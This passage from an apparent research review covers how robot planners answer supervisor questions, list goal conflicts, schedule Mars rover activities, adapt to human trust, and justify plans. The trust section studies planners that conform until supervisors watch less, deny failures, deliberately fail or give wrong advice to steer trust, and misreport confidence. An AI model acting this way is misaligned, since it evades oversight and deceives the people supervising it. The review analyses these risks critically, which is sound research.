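The planner answers by turning the question into a constraint, φ, and planning again. Every plan in the restricted model, Mₚ × φ, is also a plan in the planner's own model, Mₚ, and satisfies φ as well. A constraint can rule plans out but can't create new ones, so the best cost can't fall:

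C*(Mₚ × φ) ≥ C*(Mₚ).

The difference measures how much the supervisor's request worsens the plan. If φ is "clear the rubble between p2 and p3", the difference is 10 units. The commander can then keep the constraint, drop it or add another. The constraint applies only to this task, and the planner doesn't learn a general preference from it, so the commander may have to repeat the request for the next task.

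Fox and colleagues worked through such an exchange for two rovers that had to analyse a rock, photograph an object and analyse some soil. In the original plan, Rover 0 sampled the rock and Rover 1 did the rest. The supervisor asked why Rover 1 didn't sample the rock, so the researchers removed Rover 0's sampling action from the model and ran the planner again. In the new plan, Rover 1 did everything, so the supervisor then asked why Rover 0 was idle.

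| Requirement | What the planner produced | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Both rovers work | 53 |
| Rover 0 must not sample the rock | Rover 1 does everything | 63 |
| Rover 0 must also do something | Rover 0 drives to the rock and stops | 63 |
| What Rover 0 does must also achieve a goal | No plan found | – |

The second plan gives the supervisor a good reason to let Rover 0 sample the rock, since the mission takes 10 time units longer otherwise. The third plan meets the request without serving its purpose, because the researchers had required only that Rover 0 perform at least one action, and a pointless drive satisfied that.

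These plans show that the alternatives are worse, but a supervisor who saw only the plans would have to work out why Rover 0 has so little to do. Fox and colleagues found the reason in the problem description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil site, and only Rover 1 carries a camera that can be set up for the photograph.

### When the comparison misleads

The inequality above compares the best plans in the two models. Planners that handle durations and continuous quantities often can't find the best plan, so a supervisor's question may lead to a better plan than the original. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 standard problems and gave the planner a few minutes for each. On one problem, a question that replaced a single action cut the plan's duration from 256 to 171, because the random constraint steered the search towards a better plan.

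Conversely, the supervisor may give up a good alternative because the planner found only a bad version of it.

The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions in the time allowed. It failed on 25 per cent of the questions that removed an action from the plan, and on about 8 per cent of the rest. These removal questions correspond to "Why is A in the plan?", the question people had asked most often. A failure doesn't prove that the action is necessary, because the planner may just have run out of time. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* proposes a separate check for such cases, which examines the states the system can reach within a set limit and tries to prove that no plan exists.

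Speed was less of a problem. In each problem the researchers charted, the typical question added less than four seconds to planning time. They also tested whether constraints become unmanageable as they build up, and found that after 12 successive questions the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems within five minutes.

In another experiment, 20 volunteers used the method to understand a plan for two warehouse robots. Everyone could ask questions and see the resulting plans. For half of them, the program also highlighted how the plans and their costs differed. This group asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7) and gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the others.

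The study supports highlighting the differences, but every participant could ask questions, so it doesn't show how much asking them helped. The reported significance level is also too strong for a comparison of 20 people, which suggests that the test treated each person's several ratings as independent. Participants rated their satisfaction but didn't have to reach a plan that suited them better.

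They described the same gap in their comments as the one in the rover example. Several wanted the reason for a choice as well as the comparison, and one asked for "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

### Finding out which goals conflict

Replanning shows the supervisor one alternative at a time, which becomes slow when the supervisor has many wishes that can't all be met. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues contrast replanning with a method by Eifler and colleagues that gives the supervisor facts about all possible plans, for example that any plan with one feature must lack another.

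Fouilhé and colleagues build on that method. Let G be the set of goals the supervisor would like to achieve. A goal conflict is a set of goals C ⊆ G that no single plan can satisfy, but dropping any one goal from C leaves a set that some plan can satisfy. Here, a correction is a set of goals to give up, not a change to the supervisor's model as in earlier sections. A set R ⊆ G is a smallest correction if some plan can satisfy every goal in G outside R, and giving up only part of R wouldn't be enough.

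In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}. The parent can resolve it by giving up either of those goals, but not by giving up shopping, so the two smallest corrections are {cooking} and {match}.

The planner can show the parent that either the match or cooking must be dropped, but not which, because that depends on how much the parent values each activity. Suppose the match is worth 3, cooking 2 and shopping 1. Dropping cooking leaves the match and shopping, worth 4 in total, while dropping the match leaves cooking and shopping, worth 3. The parent should therefore drop cooking.

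When there is more than one conflict, each correction must include at least one goal from every conflict. Suppose shopping also clashed with cooking. The conflicts would be {cooking, match} and {cooking, shopping}, and the parent could resolve them by giving up cooking, which loses 2, or by giving up both the match and shopping, which loses 4.

At each step, the parent chooses which goals the next plan must satisfy. If no plan can satisfy them all, the parent can ask why, and the program lists the conflicts. The parent can also ask how to fix the problem, and the program lists the corrections. If there is a plan, the parent can ask about goals the plan leaves out. Suppose the plan includes the match but not cooking dinner, and the parent asks how to find time to cook. The program looks for corrections that keep cooking, finds {match}, and replies that the parent would need to cancel the match.

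Supervisors can add goals that occur to them along the way, including rules about the whole plan. If the parent decides never to take the children shopping, a language model can translate this into the formula

□¬at(kid, store),

which means that at every moment it must be true that the child is not at the store. The planner then treats the rule like any other goal and checks it for conflicts.

### Asking in ordinary language

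Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether a language model makes this exchange easier. They asked 131 people with no special expertise to plan a family's afternoon. Participants had 15 minutes to choose from 19 activities, each with a value from 1 to 3, and find a combination with the highest total value. Clashing times and having only one driver made most combinations impossible. The problem had 224 conflicts and 313 smallest corrections, too many for anyone to read through.

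One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and received templated answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or choose from suggestions. For them, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model from April 2025, interpreted each question, the same conflict-finding program as in the first group computed the answer, and GPT-4.1-mini put it into words. The language model didn't do the planning, and neither it nor the planner had access to the values of the activities.

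| | Language model | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value achieved (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in value was not statistically significant, but the language-model group rated their explanations as significantly more helpful for improving the plan and making the task easier. They also typed or selected half as many questions, partly because one question could cover several goals. A common suggestion was to ask whether any other goals would fit with the current ones. The program answered this by checking each remaining goal in turn.

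In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to achieve a higher value (correlation 0.33), and there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people who engage with the interface get better results from it. But more determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder on the task.

Both groups found the task hard. The best solution left out six activities, including one of the most valuable, the parent's drink with friends. Someone who started with the most valuable activities and added others wherever they fitted would not have found this solution. Even with the conflicts listed, the supervisor still has to weigh many combinations.

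The higher ratings also don't show that the answers were accurate. The language model correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91 of 100 sampled questions. The researchers didn't measure whether it summarised the conflicts correctly, and a fluent summary could leave out the one conflict that mattered to the user.

Both groups received explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't include a group without them because a 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues had found that people did better with explanations of goal conflicts than with none. The 2026 experiment therefore compares two ways of delivering the explanations and can't show how much either improved the plans.

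The study also simplified the supervisor's job. The researchers chose the goals and their values, paid a bonus for a high total, hid the sample plans, and switched off the feature for adding new goals. Participants had to balance preferences they were given, unlike the commander at the start of this section, who had to notice that one was missing.

### Steering a rover on Mars

Operators of NASA's Mars rovers have steered planners in their daily work for years. For the Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, they used a planning program called MAPGEN. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that operators could drag an activity along a timeline until it reached its earliest or latest permitted start. This showed them how far they could move the activity, but MAPGEN didn't explicitly show why it couldn't produce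 the result they wanted.

On rover missions before Perseverance, operators built the schedule by hand. This took a lot of time, and they had to allow generous margins. On average, Curiosity's activities finished 28 per cent sooner than predicted.

Perseverance's operators have used a scheduling program called Copilot since the rover landed in 2021. Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed, so a higher-priority activity can leave no room for a lower-priority one. This method suits the rover's slow computer, which was to run it later in the mission.

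When an activity doesn't fit, a companion tool called Crosscheck finds out why. It reruns the scheduler with shorter versions of the priority list to find the earliest point where the activity no longer fits. Then it looks for the smallest set of constraints that have no time in common.

Suppose a half-hour photography session is permitted only between 11:00 and 13:00, must follow a drive that ends at 14:00, and needs the camera mast, which is free from 12:00 to 16:00. The mast is free during part of the permitted hours and also after the drive, but the permitted hours end before the drive does. Crosscheck would report those last two constraints as a conflict, in the same sense as cooking and the match. The operators could then extend the permitted hours or move the drive. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest conflicting set with more than three constraints.

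Some failures can't be traced to such a pair. For example, an activity may not fit because the activities before it have together drained the battery. Crosscheck then lists the earlier activities by how much energy they used, so that operators can postpone a demanding one. The 2020 version could list activities that hadn't contributed to the shortage, such as those that ran before the battery was last full.

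The operators tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. Agrawal and colleagues report that the operators could usually tell from its notes what to change, although terms such as "valid intervals" confused people with no background in scheduling. This is the developers' own account, and it gives no figures. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) confirms that both tools were part of the mission's daily operations soon after landing.

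Until October 2023, operators sent the rover a list of fixed start times, such as 11:54:30 for a block of remote observations. Now they give the range of acceptable times for each activity, its expected duration, and what has to happen first, and a planner on the rover chooses the actual times (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*).

The main reason was energy, because Perseverance uses more power when awake than its generator produces, and the generator weakens every year. With fixed times, the rover gained little from finishing an activity early, whereas the onboard planner can start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep.

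Operators gave up control of the timing in stages. In the first stage, described in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), activities could start earlier or later but stayed in the same order. The ground software enforced this by automatically adding constraints to every plan. In the second stage, the planner could also reorder activities, extend drives and fit in optional activities. Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than developing the software.

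The team told scientists that they would still decide what each activity did and when it could happen. Optional activities also let scientists express a preference without making it a requirement, because the rover makes an optional observation only if it has enough time and power. These observations usually fit. One scientist was pleased when the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time to see them.

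Other preferences are harder to express. The onboard planner could consider a preferred time for each activity, but the team left this feature and several others switched off because they weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing and support. Connell and colleagues likewise kept some of the more complex constraints out of the operators' tools, noting that extra capabilities add to people's mental load.

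By late January 2025, the rover had carried out 257 of these plans over 429 Martian days. The new system accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since October 2023, and none of them made the team return to fixed times. Waldram reports that the rover became significantly more efficient. The evidence comes from the team that built the system. It covers the onboard planner, the new constraints and the explanation tools together, so it can't show what Crosscheck contributed.

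The operators now approve more a set of limits than a timetable. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day, so the schedule it follows can differ considerably from the one the operators saw. Another program uses the data the rover sends back to reconstruct when each activity happened, so the operators can check what the rover did before they plan again.

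## How does the supervisor's trust change the plan over repeated tasks?

The operators of the Perseverance rover gave its planner more freedom in stages as they came to trust it. A planner can also account for growing trust by conforming to the supervisor's expectations at first, so that the supervisor watches less closely, and using its optimal plans later. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Trust-Aware Planning*. They define trust as the supervisor's willingness to be vulnerable to the robot's mistakes. A supervisor shows trust by not watching the robot, or by letting it continue when it does something unexpected.

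### A decision process over trust levels

The method models repeated tasks as a Markov decision process, in which the outcome of each choice depends only on the current state and the action. The state is the supervisor's level of trust, and the action is the kind of plan the robot uses for its next task. Zahedi and colleagues used four levels, with trust values T(*i*) of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76. At level *i*, the supervisor watches the robot with probability ω(*i*), which falls as trust rises. In one demonstration they set ω(*i*) = 1 − T(*i*), so a supervisor whose trust is 0.51 watches with probability 0.49.

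The planner can choose the expected plan, the optimal plan or a compromise. A plan that the robot has explained fully also counts as expected. An expected plan always raises trust by one level, unless trust is already at the top. Any other plan π can have three results:

- Trust rises with probability 1 − ω(*i*).
- Trust stays the same with probability ω(*i*) × P(π).
- Trust falls with probability ω(*i*) × (1 − P(π)).

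P(π) ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the plan is closer to what the supervisor expects. Zahedi and colleagues set it to 0 for the optimal plan. At a trust of 0.51, the optimal plan therefore has a 0.51 probability of raising trust and a 0.49 probability of lowering it, while the expected plan is certain to raise it. An unexpected plan can raise trust because a supervisor who wasn't watching learns only that the robot reached its goal.

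The average cost of a plan also depends on whether the supervisor is watching:

(1 − ω(*i*)) × (cost if unwatched) + ω(*i*) × (cost if watched).

An expected plan has the same cost whether or not the supervisor watches. In the model, a supervisor who sees an unexpected plan stops it at some point. The plan's cost is then the cost of the actions taken so far plus a penalty for not reaching the goal.

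### Conforming first and optimising later

Suppose the robot in the rescue example carries out a similar mission every day, and the commander's map is always out of date. The rubble route costs 16, ignoring the cost of explaining, and the commander accepts it once the robot has explained the blockage. The fallen-wall route costs 6 if nobody is watching. If the commander is watching, they stop the robot after one move, and the total cost is 26, with 1 for the move and a penalty of 25 for the unfinished mission.

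| Trust | Chance that the commander watches | Average cost of the rubble route | Average cost of the fallen-wall route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 16 | 20.8 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 16 | 10.8 |

A planner that considered only the next mission would switch to the fallen-wall route at a trust of 0.51, to save 0.2 units. But conforming once more is certain to raise trust to 0.76, where the average cost is only 10.8, while the fallen-wall route has a 49 per cent chance of lowering trust to 0.26. With each mission given 90 per cent of the weight of the one before, the planner's total expected cost from a trust of 0.51 is 121.5 if it conforms now and 124.9 if it doesn't.

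The robot's best policy is to conform at the three lower trust levels and use the fallen-wall route at the top level. The commander still catches it in about a quarter of top-level missions, and it then conforms once to regain the lost trust. Starting from no trust, the total expected cost is 129, compared with 160 for a robot that always conforms.

Zahedi and colleagues found the same pattern for a simulated Mars rover. It conformed at every trust level except the highest, and its expected cost was 179, compared with 416 for always conforming. In an office setting, the robot stopped conforming one level lower for most of the parameter values they tried.

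### Ten rounds with a paid side task

To test the method, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, almost all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or label pictures. They earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal and another 100 for labelling. They lost 200 points if the robot failed, but earned 50 if they were watching and stopped it from doing something wrong. The points counted towards a small cash bonus.

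The participants' map differed from the robot's. After each round, they answered four questions about their trust in the robot, and their score determined the robot's next task. One group had a trust-aware robot, which used the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and the optimal plan at the two higher ones. In the other groups, the robot always used the expected plan, always used the optimal plan, or chose between them at random.

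The researchers added the cost of the robot's plans to the minutes people spent watching. This total averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always conformed. Most of the difference came from a single task:

| Trust level at which the robot got the task | Cost of the expected plan | Cost of the optimal plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 17 | 8 |
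| Highest | 500 | 19 |

Nearly all of the always-conforming robot's total plan cost of 3,170 came from the fourth task, since ten rounds of the first three could not have added more than 170. As people trusted the robot more, they sent it to this task, where conforming had an extremely high plan cost. The optimal plan was also less risky for trust there, because on the participants' map it looked only 6 units longer than necessary, while in the other three tasks it looked impossible. Trust-aware planning can therefore save a great deal when conforming has a very high plan cost, but 3,014 units is not a typical saving.

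In the last round, average trust was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always used the optimal plan. Both differences were statistically significant. A separate test compared how much trust had grown since the first round. In that test, the trust-aware robot's advantage over the always-optimal one was not significant (p = 0.096) until the researchers removed one possible outlier (p = 0.043). Trust rose fastest with the robot that always conformed, but not significantly faster than with the trust-aware robot.

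The researchers excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, which left about 52 of the 79 people, judging by the figures in their tests. People who trust a robot watch it less, so this rule removed people for behaviour that the robot's policy was meant to change. It cut the always-conforming group from 18 to about 10, but the trust-aware group only from 24 to about 18, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

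Zahedi and colleagues also misreport the standard deviation of cost in the always-conforming group. They print 4,045, which is too large for costs that could range only from near zero to about 5,030. A value of about 1,348 would fit their comparison of 10 people with 18 and their *t* value of 9.63, which measures the difference in cost relative to the variation between people. Even with the printed figure, *t* would be about 3.2, so the difference would still be significant.

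A larger limitation is that the experiment, like the map game described earlier, could not reveal misplaced trust, because both of the robot's plans would reach the goal. Participants who labelled pictures earned 200 points in every round, while those who watched could earn at most 100.

### Whether trust moves one step at a time

The model assumes that a supervisor's trust determines how often they watch. The experiment gave some support for this. Outside the trust-aware group, people watched in an estimated 72 per cent of rounds at the lowest trust level, and in 64, 52 and 23 per cent at the next three levels. With these rates, the model produced the same policy.

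But people may keep checking a system that they trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to reject its help, verify it or delegate fully. When their trust was high, they still rejected or verified the help in 79 per cent of trials. However, participants were only stating what they intended to do, and checking did not necessarily mean giving up a paid alternative, as it did in the robot game. A planner that used the robot game's monitoring rates for such people would greatly underestimate their scrutiny.

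Trust also changes differently from person to person. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated group of search robots and report each rise or fall in their trust. About 59 per cent responded similarly to good and bad performance, 33 per cent lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8 per cent lost it slowly and regained it quickly. Separate models for each group had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everybody. If a supervisor who loses trust quickly catches the robot with an unexpected plan, the robot might then have to follow the expected plan for several rounds instead of one.

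It is also doubtful that an expected plan always raises trust. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimated trust from the behaviour of 33 people who supervised a robot collecting objects from shelves. When trust was low, a success with an easy object did not restore it, while a success with a hard object restored it with probability 0.64. These estimates are rough because participants' trust was seldom low. In an earlier study of a robot clearing a table, trust did rise after easy successes, so the effect may depend on the task.

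A robot can also influence trust without performing better. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares what a robot might say after a failed delivery. Long explanations were the most effective at repairing trust, and denial was the most effective at preventing its loss. A planner rewarded for high trust could therefore learn to deny its failures.

AI agents that check each other's work show a similar pattern. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents stopped paying to verify a teammate that had a good record. They resumed checking after a single failure, and trust returned more slowly than it had first formed.

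### The planner gains by being watched less

In the rescue example, all the saving comes from the commander watching less. If the commander watched every mission, the fallen-wall route would always cost 26 and the robot would always conform. Watching less does no harm if the robot's map is right, because the commander saves time and the robot avoids clearing rubble needlessly. But if the map is wrong, the robot still takes the fallen-wall route when the commander is least likely to be there to stop it.

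The missions that build trust also provide little evidence about the later ones. While the robot conforms to the commander's expectations, it takes a route that works on both its own map and the commander's. Completing that route doesn't show whether the robot's map is right about the fallen walls, but the commander's trust rises as much as if it did.

In Mangalindan and colleagues' planner, the estimate of the supervisor's trust determined whether a robot known to make mistakes asked for help with hard objects. Asking the supervisor to take over scored 1 point. Trying alone scored 3 points for a success and lost 4 for a failure, and the robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so an attempt was worth 1.25 points on average if the supervisor allowed it and nothing if the supervisor interrupted. Trying alone was therefore the better choice when the chance of being allowed to continue was above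 80 per cent. Supervisors allowed it 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low, so the planner stopped asking for help once it was about 73 per cent sure that trust was high.

The robot asked for help less when people trusted it, even though it was no better at picking up hard objects. This was the right decision under the scoring rules. Eighteen people tried both this robot and one that ignored trust, and their median scores were 84 and 69, respectively. The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, so part of the gain may have come from asking at all rather than from adapting to trust. If a failure had lost 20 points instead of 4, the robot that considered trust should always have asked for help with hard objects.

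A supervisor may also be distracted for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave supervisors a second task and had the planner track both their trust and their engagement.

Zahedi and colleagues say that building complete trust is acceptable only because they assume the robot's model is correct. If the model might be wrong, they suggest including a small probability that the robot fails while nobody is watching, which would lead to a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust.

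Suppose the fallen-wall route in the rescue example has a 1 per cent chance of failing when unwatched. At the highest trust level, the robot would then go back to conforming if the penalty for failure were above about 680 units, even without counting the loss of trust. The penalty therefore works in principle, but its effect depends on the robot's estimate of its own error. A robot that is certain the walls have fallen will give failure a probability close to zero, and almost no penalty will change its plan. The experiment did not test this safeguard.

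Sreedharan and colleagues warn that trust can be "weaponized", or deliberately misused. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that misreports its confidence so that users keep delegating to it.

### Lowering trust that is too high

A planner can also use a model of trust to influence whether people intervene. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot that cleared bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table while a person decided whether to step in. When the robot could handle every object, it moved the bottles first to build trust and left the glass until last. In an online test with 201 people, this reduced interventions on the glass by 31 per cent compared with a robot that started with the glass.

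The researchers then calculated what the robot should do if it had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, it deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that the person would be more likely to take the glass themselves. In simulation, this plan gave a better average score (−1.36) than a policy of keeping trust as high as possible (−1.65).

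This planner brought the person's trust closer to what the robot's abilities justified, but only because it accurately estimated the robot's chance of failure. It did this by misleading the person about the robot's skill with bottles. Unlike this robot arm, a robot that could speak would only need to tell the person that it was likely to drop the glass.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) found a less helpful form of manipulation in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. Their simulated robot advised a person whether to wear protective gear before entering a building. When the planner assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, it sometimes deliberately gave the wrong advice. Adding a reward for gaining trust corrected this, but a planner with an inaccurate model should not have such a reward.

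*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If the car always gives way, the driver learns not to yield. Earlier planners prevented this by behaving unpredictably, which made people trust them less. The new planner weighs its influence over the driver against the driver's trust, and people trusted it more than planners designed only for influence. The driver is not a supervisor, but the example shows that a robot that consistently conforms can also teach people to take advantage of it.

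A planner needs to compare the supervisor's trust with a separate estimate of its own reliability to tell whether that trust is too high. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that makes this comparison while people use an AI system. One participant in a legal task began with a trust of 0.66 in a system whose reliability the researchers estimated at 0.93. When the estimated reliability fell to 0.73, the participant's trust did not change, and it later rose to 0.88 although the system had not improved. Across 144 recorded steps, people's trust hardly changed when the system got worse, so a planner may respond too late if it relies on the supervisor to notice a decline.

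### Watching at a fixed rate

The supervisor can also guard against misplaced trust by deciding in advance how often to watch the robot. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) calculated this rate in *To Monitor Or Not*, which predates the trust-aware planner. They noted that over repeated tasks a robot might behave safely until people stopped watching, then break their trust when the stakes were high.

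In their example, a robot has to deliver coffee and a parcel. Making two trips costs it 17.8 units. Carrying both on one tray costs 13.54, but some supervisors would object that the coffee could spill. If such a supervisor is watching, they stop the robot, and its cost rises to 26.54. When the supervisor watches for a share *q* of the time, the average cost of using the tray is

13.54 + 13*q*,

which is higher than 17.8 if *q* is more than about 0.33. A supervisor who watches for a third of the time therefore gives the robot a reason to make two trips. In the rescue example, the commander would have to watch more than half of the missions, however much they trusted the robot. The robot would then always conform, so the commander would pay for this protection with 10 extra units on every mission where the robot's map was right.

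Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between watching the robot and marking exam papers for pay. In the first of five trials, 18 watched more than they needed to, nine watched too little, and five came close to the best rate. Most moved closer to it in later trials, after seeing their results.

To calculate the rate, the supervisor has to know the robot's costs and how much the robot loses by being stopped. The robot must also commit to a plan before it knows whether the supervisor is watching. Otherwise, it would make two trips when watched and use the tray the rest of the time.

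## Do justifications help supervisors accept good plans and reject bad ones?

A supervisor who can't tell a good plan from a bad one achieves little by watching a robot or reviewing its plan. Justifications are meant to help supervisors tell the difference, and researchers often measure a justification's success by how many people accept the plan afterwards. But acceptance can rise either because people judge plans better or because the justification leads them to approve any plan.

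### Acceptance and judgement

Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans, 75 right and 25 wrong. The table compares a supervisor who sees only the plans with one who also sees persuasive justifications and one who also sees informative justifications.

| Justification | Right plans accepted (of 75) | Wrong plans accepted (of 25) | All plans accepted | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
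| None | 60 | 10 | 70 | 75 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 90 | 79 |
| Informative | 66 | 4 | 70 | 87 |

The informative justification improves the supervisor's judgement without changing how many plans they accept. The persuasive one makes them accept more wrong plans, but they still make more correct decisions overall because most of the plans are right. If accepting a wrong plan does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the persuasive justification raises the total harm from 65 to 93, while the informative one lowers it to 29.

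Psychologists measure the difference with a quantity called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right plans that the supervisor accepts, F is the share of wrong plans they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A supervisor who can't tell the plans apart has a d′ of zero, however many they accept. In the example, d′ is 1.1 without a justification, 1.2 with the persuasive one and 2.2 with the informative one. A separate measure, bias, records how readily the supervisor agrees overall.

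Researchers can calculate these measures only if their experiments include wrong plans. The rescue-map experiment described earlier had no impossible plans, so it couldn't measure how often people would accept one.

### Choosing a plan for unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have run several experiments that include wrong plans. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. In three of every eight missions, Plan B was the right one because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages before the mission, so they could catch the agent's mistake if they noticed that Plan A didn't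 fit it.

Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of what the researchers call transparency. At the lowest level, the agent showed only its plans. At the next, it also explained its reasoning in a text box and a diagram of factors such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. At the highest level, it also flagged uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

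*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews this experiment and four others. The first two columns of figures below come from that review, with the plan-only rates calculated from the increases it reports. The last column averages the first two, weighted by the experiment's ratio of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

| What the agent showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
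| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Showing people the reasoning made them more likely to accept right plans and to reject wrong ones. Showing the uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted right plans, but it raised the rate at which they rejected wrong ones by 14 percentage points.

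People trusted the agent's recommendations more when it showed its reasoning and uncertainty than when it showed only its plans, even though they also rejected more of its mistakes. Neither their workload nor their response time increased.

Each person saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so an individual's rejection rate is very coarse. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a false reason, such as one given by a robot that had mistaken a shadow for a gap in a wall.

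### Does showing uncertainty help?

Later experiments gave less consistent results. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) found that transparency improved performance, trust and the agent's perceived usability, but that showing uncertainty could lower trust and perceived usability. In a 2016 report of their work that Bhaskara reviews, the agent also predicted how well each plan would succeed. People accepted correct recommendations most often when the agent added its uncertainty, but they rated that version the least usable. The 2016 report gave no significance tests for these differences. It also gave no rejection rates, so the higher acceptance could reflect better judgement or just more agreement with the agent.

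In a later study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), the same team tested an agent that helped people defend a base with several kinds of vehicles. According to a review of the vehicle experiments, this was one of those in which transparency led people to use the agent's advice more accurately without taking longer or increasing their workload.

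More detail can also undo the benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When it also stated how old the fog report was, the improvement disappeared. The age of the report was relevant, but people had to decide for themselves what an hour-old report implied about the route.

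### Faster agreement without better rejection

A larger vehicle experiment shows that a detailed justification can help supervisors accept good plans without helping them reject bad ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles in each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of being seen, given conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

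In half of the missions, the program showed only how much weight it gave each factor. In the other half, it also charted its calculations, including every condition it had taken into account. If it had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so people could find the mistake directly by comparing the two.

The 64 participants who received no confidence ratings produced these averages:

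| | Weights only | Full calculations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (out of 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The paper's detailed figures and statistical tests both show that acceptance rose, although one summary table reverses the two acceptance rates. Sensitivity also rose, so the extra information improved people's judgement on average. But almost all of the improvement came from correct recommendations, and people became more inclined to agree.

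In 20 practice missions without advice, the same participants had chosen the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the program and chosen as accurately as before, they would have rejected roughly 84 per cent of its wrong recommendations, but they rejected 73 per cent. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and were few, but it suggests that the advice led people to make mistakes they could have avoided.

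An error in the chart also did not always mean the recommendation was wrong. In a tenth of the missions where the recommendation was right, the researchers included errors too small to change the answer, so people had to work out whether each error mattered. This made the test more realistic and the checking harder.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that two of their earlier experiments produced the same bias towards agreement. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency even made people reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that transparency made people check the advice less and decide faster on high-risk missions, without making their decisions more accurate. The paper counts less checking as a benefit. It saves effort, but a supervisor's job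 is to catch the planner's errors, and people got no better at that.

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the program was "highly" confident (right 90 per cent of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60 per cent of the time). They rejected 74 per cent of wrong recommendations when confidence was lower and only 64 per cent when it was higher. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall these students did no better than the others.

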